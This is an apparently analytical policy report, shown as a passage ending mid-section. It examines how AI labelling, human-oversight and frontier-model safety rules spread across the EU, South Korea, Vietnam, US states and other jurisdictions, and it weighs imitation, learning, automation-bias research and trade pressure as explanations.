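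These two explanations probably account for most of the spread of labelling duties (around 75%). Imitation explains more of the wording than of the decision to act, especially in South Korea and Vietnam. Learning about results explains almost none of the spread. The first large body of evidence on results could come from China. Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025) reported that companies there, including DeepSeek and the video network Douyin, introduced labels or detection tools in September 2025. India finished its rules five months later and could have checked by then whether Chinese users had become harder to fool, but its published reasons do not mention China's experience.

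## The requirement of human oversight

Human oversight is the oldest of the three shared rules. France restricted automated decisions in 1978, more than forty years before the European Commission proposed the AI Act, so governments have had much longer to find out whether human review works than whether risk tiers or labels do. Two versions are now common. One lets people ask a human to review an automated decision, such as a rejected loan application. The other requires a company to have people supervise the software while it is in use.

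### From a French ban to GDPR Article 22

The French law followed a scandal over SAFARI, a project to link the government's records on every citizen through a single identifier. Djeffal (2020) traces the law's drafting in *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions*. The government's 1976 draft barred courts and public authorities from judging a person's behaviour solely by automated processing. Parliament extended the ban to private companies and made it stricter for judges, who could not use an automated personality profile even as an aid. Legislators had looked at "crime coefficients" in the United States and feared a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer". They were guarding against a future danger, since the SAFARI scandal concerned data collection rather than automated decisions.

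France then insisted on a similar rule in the EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995, which every member state had to write into national law. In 1992, during the drafting, the European Commission warned that a computer's output has "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character" and that a human decision-maker may give it too much weight. The final text still covered only decisions "based solely on automated processing". If a bank employee signed off on every refusal the computer recommended, the bank could argue that the rule did not apply.

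The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive, kept the word "solely". Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. A bank that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. The European Parliament had wanted to cover decisions made "solely or predominantly" by machine and to require an explanation after the human assessment. That would have closed much of the gap left by "solely", but it was dropped during the negotiations. Lawyers still disagree about how much a person must do before a decision stops being "solely" automated.

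The rule also spread outside the EU, often with its wording. Uruguay's 2008 law lists the directive's four examples of automated assessment in the same order: performance at work, credit, reliability and conduct. Senegal and Morocco adopted the French structure, including the stricter rule for judges, in articles almost identical to each other. But Mexico, Montenegro and Tunisia had no such rule when Djeffal compared members of the Council of Europe's data-protection treaty, so joining the treaty did not lead every government to adopt the rule.

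Trade may explain some of this copying. EU law restricts transfers of personal data to countries whose protection the Commission does not consider adequate, so foreign companies that process European data had a reason to want a matching law at home. The Commission approved Uruguay's protection in 2012.

### How international bodies passed on the phrase

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) set out the first intergovernmental principles on AI. It originally called for a "capacity for human determination". In 2024 the OECD replaced "human determination" with "human agency and oversight", as Giardini and Fritz (2024) note in *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles*. An EU expert group had used that phrase as the first heading in its April 2019 ethics guidelines. The phrase also appears in an optional passage in a December 2023 draft of the Council of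 Europe's AI convention. The next two items in the draft, on technical robustness and privacy, match the EU group's next two headings.

The OECD pooled the expertise of more than 50 people from government, industry, trade unions and universities, who met four times between September 2018 and February 2019 to work on the principles. If they concluded from their combined knowledge that oversight helps, that is learning in the second sense that Blatter and colleagues describe, in which a community of experts comes to agree. But the OECD's account of the process describes who took part and mentions no test of whether human reviewers correct machines. Its five-year review in 2024 found that the principles were a useful reference for national policymaking, which is a finding about their influence. By then, according to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*, 47 jurisdictions had endorsed them. Endorsement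 commits a government to little, because the principles are not binding and mention oversight only as an example of a safeguard.

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 member states, tried to go further. Amoroso (2025), in *Is there a Human Oversight Requirement in the AI Framework Convention?*, traces the human oversight provisions through the drafts of the Council's AI treaty. The 2022 draft gave people a right to human review of AI decisions that affected their rights and, where appropriate, the option of dealing with a human instead of an AI system. The drafters had removed the right to review by July 2023 and the option of human contact by December. The final treaty requires "effective procedural guarantees" but does not mention human oversight. The drafters met in private, but Amoroso cites reports that the United States opposed binding language and that other governments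 gave way to secure its signature.

The treaty's explanatory report, which is not binding, still recommends human oversight. It says that AI systems should have built-in constraints they cannot override, and that overseers need "competence, training and authority". This sentence is nearly identical to one in the preamble of the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act. The report therefore keeps the EU's wording without the binding duty. By October 2026 the convention had 21 signatories, but only the EU had ratified it, according to Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. It needs five ratifications to take effect.

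The AI Act has the most detailed human oversight duty. The European Commission's official text of *Article 14*, as amended in July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. If a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Governments that consider this check disproportionate can exempt police and border authorities from it.

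| Text | Shared words | What the human has to do |
|---|---|---|
| French law, 1978 | "Solely" automated | Take part in official and private decisions that judge someone's behaviour |
| EU directive, 1995 | "Solely" automated | Take part, or in some cases hear the person's point of view |
| GDPR Article 22, 2016 | "Solely" automated, "human intervention" | Intervene on request, listen, and deal with a challenge |
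| OECD principles, revised 2024 | "Human agency and oversight" | Nothing specific |
| EU AI Act, Article 14, 2024 | "Human oversight" | Understand the system's limits, watch for faults, interpret results, and override or stop it if necessary |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | "Human oversight", only in the explanatory report | Review decisions before or after they are made, as a recommendation |

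Later laws draw on both versions of the rule. South Korea requires that people be assigned to oversee high-impact AI, and Vietnam requires that people be able to intervene, both of which resemble Article 14. Colorado's 2026 law, which gives rejected applicants human review on request, is closer to the GDPR. Even governments that prefer light regulation use the idea. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, finds that keeping a "human in the loop" is becoming the default safeguard for government AI in the United States, in both the White House's policy framework and state legislation.

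### Green's study of 41 policies

Ben Green (2021) collected 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and compared them with research on how people use algorithmic advice. Some of the policies restrict fully automated decisions, some stress that officials can depart from the algorithm's advice, and others require "meaningful" human input. Green concluded that people are generally unable to do what these policies require of them. Reviewers tend to defer to the algorithm, and training only partly prevents this.

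Green's second objection is that oversight can give agencies a reason to adopt tools they should reject. Suppose a welfare office buys software that wrongly flags a family for fraud, and a caseworker approves the flag. The office can blame the caseworker, and the vendor can say a human made the final decision, even if the caseworker had no way to check the result. Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review the justification and evidence before the agency could use the algorithm. None of the texts in the table explicitly requires such evidence.

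The first version of the study appeared in September 2021, five months after the Commission proposed the AI Act and almost three years before the EU published the final text. Legislators in the EU, South Korea, Colorado and Vietnam could all have read it before they passed their laws. Much of the research it relies on was even older.

### Why reviewers miss errors

The argument for human review is that people and machines make different mistakes. Amoroso points out that an AI system finds statistical patterns without understanding them, so a person may notice an absurd result that the system cannot detect. Suppose a bank's software refuses 200 applicants, ten of them wrongly, and a loan officer working alone would have approved eight of those ten. If the officer judges each file independently, only two wrong refusals remain.

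Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and check it less carefully, undermines this argument. If seeing the software's verdict leads the officer to accept four of the eight errors they would otherwise have caught, six wrong refusals remain. Psychologists have known about this bias for decades. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 1999 aviation experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, in which people followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves. It also describes a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when an AI system showed them a wrong answer.

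*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports an experiment in which 46 physicians gave 736 answers to medical cases, both unaided and with advice from a language model. The advice raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%, but supporting citations made it more persuasive whether or not it was right. When the advice was wrong and the physician's own answer had been right, physicians resisted the advice 92% of the time if it had no supporting citation, but only 35% of the time if it had one. Supporting citations also raised the rate at which they accepted correct advice from 34% to 77%.

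That finding is a problem for laws that rely on giving reviewers more information. An earlier experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, reported in *AI Consilium* (2026), raises the same problem. Biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. *AI Consilium* also describes a 2026 randomised trial in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion. But the doctors working with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone. Laws that add a reviewer to an AI system are based on the assumption that the two together will do better than the system alone.

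Doctors in another trial were seldom misled by AI. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) had eight pathologists assess cases with and without AI. Accuracy fell after AI assistance in 32 observations (0.6%), and only 12 of these (0.2% of the total) met the strict definition of harm from adopting the AI's error. Both percentages are shares of all the roughly 5,000 observations, including the many in which the AI may have been right. If the AI was wrong in 500 observations, the 12 cases of harm would be about 2% of its errors, but if it was wrong in only 50, they would be 24%. The trial is good evidence that this AI was safe to use with these pathologists, but weaker evidence that they would catch the errors of a worse system.

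Most of this research is about medicine, where reviewers have years of training and a correct answer usually exists. A loan officer or a caseworker may do worse. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on oversight is either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks, so there is little evidence about how reviewers perform on the job. Even good reviewers cannot correct cases they never see. In a small exploratory test of an AI system that classified documents, *Beyond accuracy* (2026) found that the system's configuration affected which outputs would go to a person. The paper did not test the reviewers.

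### Whether the laws require good working conditions

Defenders of oversight can reply that many of these failures come from bad working conditions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) argues that overseers need expertise in the subject or training in detecting AI failures, and that employers should design the job carefully. A reviewer also needs enough time for each case, access to the underlying facts and the authority to overturn the result. The laws cover these conditions unevenly.

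| Text | Time | Authority | Information | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| OECD principles | Not mentioned | General call for a way to override unsafe systems | General transparency | Not specified for reviewers |
| EU AI Act | Not mentioned | Required | Required | Required |
| Council of Europe explanatory report | Not mentioned | Recommended | Not specified for reviewers | Recommended |

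The AI Act comes closest to requiring enough time for review. Separately from Article 14, it requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and "support". A regulator could interpret "support" to include time, but the Act sets no minimum. If the bank's loan officer has to review all 200 refusals in an eight-hour day, each gets less than two and a half minutes. That may be enough to spot a missing document but not to reconsider someone's finances.

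Article 14 of the EU's AI Act also addresses automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system, by requiring providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it. Awareness is a weak remedy if Green is right about the limits of training. A stronger one would be to plant known errors in reviewers' work and count how many they catch. If the loan officer missed six of ten planted errors, the bank would know that its oversight was failing, and could reduce the caseload or have the officer decide before seeing the software's verdict. Article 14 would allow such a test but does not expressly require one.

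Some reasons for human review do not depend on accuracy. The French legislators of the 1970s accepted that humans make mistakes but still worried that automated decisions would lose their "humane character". Someone who has lost a benefit may value the chance to explain their situation to a person who has to answer for the decision. This is a good reason for the GDPR's right to be heard, but a weaker one for Article 14 of the AI Act, which aims to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

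### Did the rule spread despite the evidence?

The French law and the 1995 directive came before most research on automation bias, so lawmakers had little evidence to draw on. The Commission deserves some credit for anticipating the problem in 1992. The timing test gives a different result for the AI laws of the 2020s, because by then research findings were available and many were discouraging.

Lawmakers seem to have made little use of trials of human review. Djeffal's and Amoroso's histories of the drafting mention worries about responsibility, power and human rights, but no such trials. The EU's clause on automation bias is the best sign of learning, since it shows that the drafters knew how oversight fails. They added a warning but still assumed that a well-informed person can catch the errors.

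The wording is strong evidence of borrowing, since the directive's four examples reappear in Uruguay and the AI Act's sentence reappears in the explanatory report. Exposure to trade may have helped spread the older data-protection rule, because of the restrictions on data transfers, but it explains the OECD's principles less well, since they do not make market access depend on oversight. Pressure from Washington reportedly worked against the clause in the Council of Europe's negotiations.

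The evidence has not led governments to change course either. The United Kingdom has replaced Article 22 in its version of the GDPR, as *Automated individual decision-making* records, but the new articles still rely on human intervention as a safeguard. The EU's 2026 amendments delayed Article 14 along with the other high-risk duties but left its wording unchanged.

Imitation is therefore probably (around 65%) the main reason that oversight clauses recur in AI laws. The main alternative is that governments trusted an expert consensus formed in bodies such as the OECD, which would be a kind of learning, though not from results. Given the evidence, lawmakers had a reason to require proof that human reviewers catch errors, but they copied the clause without adding that requirement. The evidence does not show that human review is useless, so they had no reason to abandon it.

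## Trade pressure from the EU and the United States

A large market can influence other countries' AI rules without persuading anyone that its own rules are good. Anu Bradford named the EU's version of this influence the Brussels effect in 2012. The effect is de facto when companies follow EU rules outside the EU even though no other government requires them to, and de jure when other governments write similar rules into their own laws.

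Bradford's theory sets conditions for the effect. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, restate and extend them for AI:

- A large market. Leaving the EU has to cost a company more than complying with its rules. Siegmann and Anderljung put the EU's share of the world AI market at 15% or more.
- Strict rules. If another country's rules are stricter on every point, companies have no reason to use the EU's as their standard.
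- Capable regulators. They need the expertise to write workable rules and the power to punish companies that ignore them.
- Buyers and suppliers who stay. A bank can move money to a country with weaker rules, but a software company cannot take its European customers with it.
- Products that are costly to split by region. Otherwise a company will sell one version in Europe and another elsewhere.

### One version or two

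Suppose a company sells its CV-ranking program both in the EU and elsewhere. If it stays in the EU, it has to build a compliant version. It then decides whether to sell that version everywhere. In a simplified form of Siegmann and Anderljung's condition, it will do so if

*A* − *a* > *B* − *d*

*A* is what the compliant version would earn outside the EU, and *a* is the extra cost of complying on those sales. *B* is what a non-compliant version would earn there, and *d* is the cost of maintaining two versions.

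Suppose *A* is €19.6 million, *a* is €0.2 million, *B* is €20 million and *d* is €1 million (all invented figures). A single version then earns €19.4 million outside the EU and a separate one earns €19 million, so the company sells the compliant program worldwide. If maintaining two versions costs only €0.3 million, the separate version earns €19.7 million, and non-European applicants get the program without the European safeguards.

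The cost of making a separate version of an AI product for Europe depends on how early in development the versions must diverge. If a company has to rebuild its training data to remove a bias, it must develop the two versions separately from an early stage. It is much easier to show only European visitors a notice that they are talking to a chatbot.

Companies can also split their products by releasing them later in Europe than elsewhere. A Centre for the Governance of AI study of 375 language models, reported by Euronews (2026), found that 11% of advanced releases came to Europe later than to the United States or not at all, and attributed this to EU data protection rules. Companies therefore seldom abandon the European market, as the theory predicts, but they sometimes delay releases there.

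### From compliance to lobbying

The de facto effect can lead to new laws through a chain of decisions:

1. The EU adopts a strict rule, and a multinational company complies with it in Europe.
2. The company finds one version cheaper than two and applies the rule worldwide.
3. In its home country, it now competes with local firms that do not pay for compliance.
4. It lobbies its own government to impose the same rule on everyone.
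5. The government agrees more readily because some of its companies already comply.

Siegmann and Anderljung found only one clear case of companies that followed an EU rule promoting it abroad. European companies that followed the EU's environmental management scheme joined green groups in promoting it, and in 1996 it became the basis of an international standard, ISO 14001. The heads of Alphabet, Apple and Microsoft later called for an American privacy law like the GDPR, but Siegmann and Anderljung could not tell whether the three companies lobbied for one. Companies have more often helped spread rules from California, whose car emission standards spread to the rest of the United States and abroad.

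The best-documented lobbying on AI has instead been for lighter rules. American companies urged South Korea to adopt them, and technology companies fought Colorado's duties. This does not refute the theory, because the EU's high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027, and a company that has not yet paid to comply has no compliance costs that it would want its rivals to share.

### A forecast from 2022 and what followed

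Siegmann and Anderljung described three other ways EU rules could enter foreign law. A government might use the EU text as a blueprint because it has seen good results or because it expects them. They borrowed Shipan and Volden's distinction between learning and imitation for this route. The EU might also promote its rules in standards bodies and negotiations, or it might make a benefit such as market access conditional on similar rules. Siegmann and Anderljung expected the blueprint route to matter most and thought conditional benefits were an unlikely route for AI rules.

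A government that likes the EU's AI rules can use them as a blueprint even if its companies sell nothing in Europe, so a copied law is not in itself evidence of the EU's market power.

| Forecast in 2022, based on the Commission's draft | Outcome by late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Governments will mostly copy the EU text by choice | South Korea, Vietnam and Brazil's Senate borrowed from it without a known EU condition | Right |
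| Duties for high-risk AI will spread more easily than the structure of the Act | Both spread, and several governments chose economy-wide laws | Partly right |
| Brazil will probably regulate sector by sector | Its Senate passed an economy-wide bill with risk tiers | Wrong so far |
| Close trading partners of the EU are especially likely to copy | The United Kingdom and Switzerland preferred sectoral rules | Wrong in two important cases |
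| Other governments will require disclosure of AI content, perhaps following California | Labelling spread widely, with China among the first to require it | Right about the spread |
| Companies will apply some high-risk duties worldwide, for example to medical devices | The duties do not apply yet | Too early to judge |

The EU is the largest trading partner of both the United Kingdom and Switzerland, while Vietnam, Brazil and Colombia depend much less on trade with it. If dependence on the European market drove governments to copy the AI Act, Switzerland should have been among the first to do so. But British and Swiss companies must already follow the Act when they sell AI in the EU, so a matching law at home would gain them little.

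Alex Engler made a more cautious forecast the same year in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*. Engler expected the Act to affect AI in regulated products worldwide but leave many localised systems untouched. Engler also expected most websites and apps to disclose chatbots to users everywhere, while Siegmann and Anderljung expected a weaker effect on disclosure because companies can easily limit notices to one region. The EU's disclosure duty has applied only since August 2026, so it is too early to know who was right.

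### Companies that cite the AI Act

The best-known recent evidence for a Brussels effect in AI comes from the Thomson Reuters Foundation, the charitable arm of the news and information company. According to the foundation's figures, reported in Hajdari's *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, 13% of 2,973 companies worldwide have a formal framework for governing AI. Of those, 53% cite the EU's Act, and 47% of the companies that cite it are headquartered outside the EU.

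Each percentage applies to a smaller group than the one before:

| Group | Share of the previous group | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| All companies | – | 2,973 |
| Have an AI governance framework | 13% | 386 |
| Also cite the EU's Act | 53% | 205 |
| Also have headquarters outside the EU | 47% | 96 |

The "nearly half" in the headlines therefore refers to about 96 companies, or 3% of the sample. American companies make up 35% of them, or about 34. Information technology firms account for nearly 40% of the non-EU group, and communications and financial firms for another 29%.

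The 47% is also hard to interpret without knowing how many companies in the sample are European. If four-fifths of the sample were based outside the EU, about 4% of the non-EU companies would cite the Act, compared with about 18% of the EU companies. The Act would then still be mainly a European concern.

Hajdari writes that the non-EU companies have no legal obligation to follow the Act, but later explains that it covers any organisation whose AI is used in the EU. An American company that sells a hiring program in Germany may cite the Act because it has to comply there. That would be ordinary enforcement of EU law, and would become a Brussels effect only if the company also gave American applicants the European safeguards. The published percentages do not show whether it does. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, treats the percentages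 as a sign of wider influence, but notes that some American firms responded to earlier EU digital laws by changing only their European services.

Citing a law also doesn't show that a company obeys it. The dataset, which is also the basis of Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026), combines public disclosures with companies' survey answers, according to Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report*. Only 12.4% of the companies have a policy requiring a person to review individual AI decisions, and Thomson Reuters reports that 72% carry out no AI impact assessments. The figures are good evidence that some large companies, especially in technology, watch EU regulation closely, but they are not evidence of why a parliament in Seoul or Hanoi passed a law.

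### Conditions the EU can impose

EU membership is the clearest case of leverage. A country that joins has to accept the whole body of EU law, apart from any temporary exceptions it negotiates. Montenegro, Serbia, Moldova and Ukraine are all candidates, so each will have to apply the AI Act if it joins. The condition is explicit, the EU can enforce it by refusing membership, and the candidate knows what it would lose. If Serbia adopts the EU's risk tiers word for word, the membership requirement is enough to explain why, whether or not its officials admire them.

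The membership condition explains little about the countries in the earlier cases, because none of them is a candidate. But including candidates in a count of the world's AI laws could be misleading. Suppose 20 countries had EU-style risk tiers and eight of them were preparing for membership. Only the other 12 would provide evidence about voluntary copying.

The EU's limits on data transfers give it a weaker form of leverage over countries that do not want to join. Japan had to adopt supplementary rules for data from the EU before the European Commission approved Japan's data protection as adequate. This is a documented case of a country changing its rules in return for a benefit, but the rules concern personal data rather than AI.

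The AI Act has no similar approval for whole countries, so copying it doesn't give a country's exporters easier access to the EU. Agreements to recognise each other's product tests, which Vietnamese legislators hoped for, could change that. But Vietnam's published reasons for its law don't mention an EU offer.

### The charge that EU influence harms poorer countries

In *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South*, Bhatti (2026) calls the spread of EU digital rules "regulatory imperialism". Bhatti wrote the paper for the Center for Data Innovation, which is affiliated with ITIF, a think tank that receives funding from technology companies. Those companies would benefit if fewer governments adopted strict rules.

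Bhatti argues that the EU forces poorer countries to copy rules they had no part in writing. Their companies then spend money on compliance instead of new products, and their governments need regulators they can barely afford. Kenya, for example, borrowed heavily from the GDPR although the African Union already had its own data protection convention. Bhatti recommends flexible rules developed within each region.

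The case for trade pressure is strongest on data transfers. The European Commission alone decides which countries protect data adequately, and Bhatti cites a study that found up to 14% more digital trade among countries with its approval. That gives governments a substantial reason to follow the EU.

The evidence of economic harm is weaker. Bhatti cites estimates that restrictions on data reduced South Africa's output by 9.1% and Indonesia's by 7.8% between 2013 and 2018, but almost all of that period came before the GDPR began to apply in May 2018. Much of the argument also concerns privacy law, where an approval system makes the charge of coercion plausible, and the AI Act has no such system.

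Privacy Laws & Business's *EU AI Act: Will there be Brussels effect(s)?* quotes Bradford as saying that the EU "does not need to impose its standards coercively on anyone". In Bradford's account, companies often apply EU rules worldwide because it suits them. This answers the charge of coercion better for companies than for governments that need the Commission's approval. For AI, Brazil is better evidence against the charge, since groups there demanded protection from discrimination for their own reasons.

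A copied law can do harm even if nobody imposed it. The Colombian lender that cannot inspect its foreign supplier's model would have the same problem whether legislators copied the duty under pressure or out of admiration. The objection that poorer countries may lack the means to enforce EU-style duties therefore does not depend on Bhatti's claim about imperialism.

### What American trade agreements require

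The United States has used trade negotiations to press other countries to change their digital rules. CCIA's *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026) compares ten "agreements on reciprocal trade" that the Trump administration concluded with Malaysia, Indonesia, Cambodia, Argentina, Bangladesh, Taiwan, Jordan, Ecuador, El Salvador and Guatemala. The paper's categories include platforms, data, source code and taxes, but not AI regulation. CCIA represents technology companies, so it had good reason to point out any clause that restrained AI laws.

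Malaysia's agreement shows what these texts do and do not restrict. The main text, in The American Presidency Project's *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025), does not mention AI. Three of its clauses could nevertheless affect an AI law:

- Malaysia may not discriminate against American digital services. A duty on every image generator to label its output would be compatible with this, but a duty written to catch only American generators would not. A footnote adds that Malaysia keeps the right to regulate in the public interest.
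- It may not demand source code as a condition of doing business. A regulator can still require a company to hand over code or an algorithm for a specific investigation. Malaysia could therefore investigate a hiring program that rejected too many women, but it could not make every American supplier hand over its code before sale.
- It must admit American goods that meet applicable American or international standards without further conformity assessment. This could matter for AI in physical products. If Malaysia introduced its own compulsory test for AI in X-ray machines, an American manufacturer could argue that its machines were exempt.

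Malaysia must also consult the United States before signing a digital trade agreement that jeopardises "essential U.S. interests". Malaysia's trade minister said this requires only consultation, not American approval (Malay Mail, 2025). But under a separate clause, the United States may end its own agreement with Malaysia and restore its tariffs if Malaysia signs a free trade or preferential economic agreement that threatens those interests and consultations fail. Malaysia would have to weigh that risk if the EU wanted it to accept EU-style AI rules in a trade deal.

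American negotiators named the particular rules they wanted removed. Malaysia agreed to stop requiring American social media and cloud companies to pay 6% of their local revenue into a domestic fund, and to drop an order to route certain internet traffic through local servers. Cambodia promised not to introduce a digital competition law that unreasonably restricts American commerce. Indonesia agreed to exempt American companies from local content requirements and to let accredited American bodies test communications equipment. None of these clauses requires a government to repeal AI rules on risk tiers, labels or human oversight.

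South Korea's deal is less binding but has broader wording. In a November 2025 fact sheet, South Korea promised that American companies would face no discrimination or "unnecessary barriers" in digital services law. An AI requirement could count as an unnecessary barrier even if it applied equally to Korean firms. But the promise is not part of a treaty and, as ITIF complains, American companies have no means of enforcing it.

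### Complaints about AI and complaints about AI law

Each spring the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) publishes the National Trade Estimate, a list of foreign trade barriers. USTR (2026) released the latest edition on 31 March. It covers 63 markets, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Impact of Reciprocal Trade Agreements Examined in Annual Trade Barrier Report*.

The Korean chapter grew by three pages to ten, partly because of a new section on AI, which dealt with government purchasing. The Asia Business Daily's *Three More Pages on Korea's Digital Barriers* reports that American officials objected to limits on bids in a 2025 tender for graphics processors, the chips that train and run AI models. They also complained about security certification. Neither complaint is about the AI Basic Act, although a headline about "AI barriers" could easily suggest otherwise.

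| Government | American complaint or demand | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Bill on digital platforms; fees for using networks | Platforms and telecoms |
| South Korea | Limits on sending location data abroad | Data |
| South Korea | Tender for AI chips; security certification | Procurement |
| Malaysia | Payments by social media and cloud companies | Platforms |
| Cambodia | Possible digital competition law | Platforms |
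| Vietnam | Protection of intellectual property | Intellectual property |

The complaints about platforms led USTR to cancel a meeting with Korean officials over Seoul's digital regulations and its actions against American technology firms, according to reporting cited in CSIS's *Where Sovereignty Meets Statecraft*. By contrast, American officials have treated the AI Basic Act as a law to comply with. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US Commerce Department guide, advises American companies to assess their compliance before launching a product.

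Vietnam is the strongest case against the idea that American pressure deters governments from regulating AI. The United States bought nearly 30% of Vietnam's goods exports in 2024, at least twice the EU's share. Vietnam still passed an AI law with European features in December 2025, despite constant American tariff threats that year. USTR opened an investigation of Vietnam in May 2026 over intellectual property. In 2025, seven months after Brazil's Senate passed the AI bill, USTR had opened an investigation of Brazil that covered digital trade and electronic payments, among other subjects.

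Pressure on the EU is broader and harder to classify. In April 2026, U.S. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer told Congress that the administration wanted "outcomes" on digital regulation from South Korea, Australia and the EU (The Korea Times, 2026). Greer preferred negotiation but said "we will use the tools if needed", according to The Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Trade Representative*. Those tools include Section 301, a law that lets his office investigate unfair foreign practices and impose tariffs. "Digital regulation" could include the AI Act, but it also covers the EU's platform laws, which affect American companies' existing businesses more directly.

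### Whether either power changed an AI rule

To show that leverage changed an AI rule, researchers would need evidence of a demand about that rule, a credible reward or penalty, and a government that changed course because of it. EU candidate countries that adopt the AI Act to gain membership meet this standard. Other cases have only some of this evidence.

| Rule | Possible pressure | Evidence for it | Other explanation |
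|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam's risk tiers | Access to the EU market | Legislators hoped for mutual recognition | Imitation, with no known EU demand |
| South Korea's suspension of fines | American trade demands | Officials considered American companies' views and possible trade disputes | Korean startups were not ready |
| EU's delay of its high-risk duties | American criticism | The Commission considered a pause while under US pressure | Technical standards were late |
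| Council of Europe treaty's flexible treatment of private companies | American opposition to binding rules | Reports from closed negotiations | Other governments may also have wanted flexibility |

South Korea is the most plausible case of American trade pressure. The ministry set the minimum length of its grace period in the same month as the trade fact sheet, but it had raised the idea two months earlier, and Korean companies wanted more time. American pressure was probably not the main cause, but it may have made the decision easier, and there is perhaps a 35% chance that it made a real difference.

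The Council of Europe treaty is better evidence of American influence on AI rules, though not of trade pressure, since no tariff was involved. The treaty sets a general requirement for AI oversight but lets each government choose how to deal with private companies' use of AI. Other governments reportedly accepted this flexibility to secure an American signature.

The Supreme Court's February 2026 ruling against Trump's country-specific tariffs offers a weak test of whether tariff threats were holding back AI laws. St. Louis, of Public Citizen, a consumer group that opposes the reciprocal agreements, argues in *Trump's Updated "Special Book"* that the threat of those tariffs had bullied governments into signing them. If the same threat had been holding back AI laws, some governments might have revived their plans after the ruling. South Korea kept its grace period, but governments had only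 a few months to act and little reason to think the threat was over. In July, new tariffs of 10% and 12.5% on most imports replaced a temporary global duty, as Law360's *US To Impose Widespread Tariffs As Temporary Duties Expire* reported.

Outside the EU candidate countries, an explicit trade condition is unlikely (around 10%) to have been the main reason for any of the risk-tier laws and bills in South Korea, Vietnam, Brazil and Colombia. American influence on what governments omitted is harder to rule out, because a government that drops a duty from a draft may leave no public record of the reason, while one that adopts a rule to please a trading partner usually leaves a text that can be compared with the partner's.

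## Laws aimed at catastrophic risks from the most capable models

Under the EU's risk tiers, a hiring program is high-risk because of what employers use it for. A second set of rules applies to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, regardless of how they are used. These rules mainly address catastrophic risk. The EU, South Korea, California, New York and Illinois all have them.

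### Duties in five jurisdictions

The EU's AI Act calls the most capable models "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Their developers must test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A voluntary code of practice, separate from the one on labelling, has a safety and security chapter that explains how to comply. Companies that sign it agree to examine four dangers in particular: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

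California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, have the same core requirement. South Korea's AI Basic Act requires developers of very large models to manage risks throughout a model's life and send the results to the science ministry.

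| Jurisdiction | Threshold | Safety framework | Deadline for reporting incidents | Outside audit | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 10²⁵ operations in training | Under the code, goes to the regulator, with a public summary where needed | Without undue delay; two to 15 days under the code | Outside evaluation in most cases under the code | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
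| California | 10²⁶ operations; $500 million in revenue for the fullest duties | Published | 15 days | None | $1 million |
| New York | Same as California | Published | 72 hours | None | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois | Same as California | Published, from 2028 | 72 hours | Every year, from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| South Korea | 10²⁶ operations, with further criteria | Results go to the ministry | No fixed deadline | None | 30 million won |

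All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The figures for fines in California and Illinois come from summaries by BillTrack50, a bill-tracking service, and Carahsoft, a software distributor. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, a $1 million fine is 0.01% of turnover, far below the EU's 3%.

The revenue threshold matters as much as the computing threshold. In all three states, a start-up that trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations but earns only $50 million a year must report critical safety incidents and publish basic facts about the model, such as its intended uses. It needs no safety framework, although its model could be as dangerous as a larger company's. Such a start-up would be at the frontier, whereas California's legislators wanted to avoid burdening small companies "behind the frontier".

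### One text in three states

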